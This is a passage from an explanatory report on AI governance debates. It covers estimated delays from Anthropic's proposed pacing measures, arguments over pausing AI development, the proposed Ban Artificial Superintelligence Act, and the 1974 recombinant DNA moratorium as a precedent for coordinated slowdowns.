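*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much these measures would achieve. The six-week delay, during which Anthropic's other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The waiting periods would have a larger effect because they apply to one model after another.

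| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume the waits apply throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland is instead measuring the time the world gains, which could be a few days even if Anthropic loses six weeks of its lead. This is why Axios describes the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be safer if everyone slowed down but each has a reason to keep going. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September that the industry was split over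 a coordinated slowdown.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China. He thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He hopes that careful companies will attract better staff and that their rivals will copy them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

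A law could bind all American companies at once. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

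Neither ban would bind foreign developers, and the narrower one would not address much of the problem. An employer can replace a clerk with AI that is far from superintelligent, and institutions could keep adopting today's models during a pause.

The Red King effect supports slowing down only under some conditions, since slower evolution sometimes helps a species and sometimes hurts it. But people, unlike species, can agree with their rivals to slow down, and they have done so before. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. But little commercial money was at stake then, and far fewer laboratories could do the work than can now use AI.
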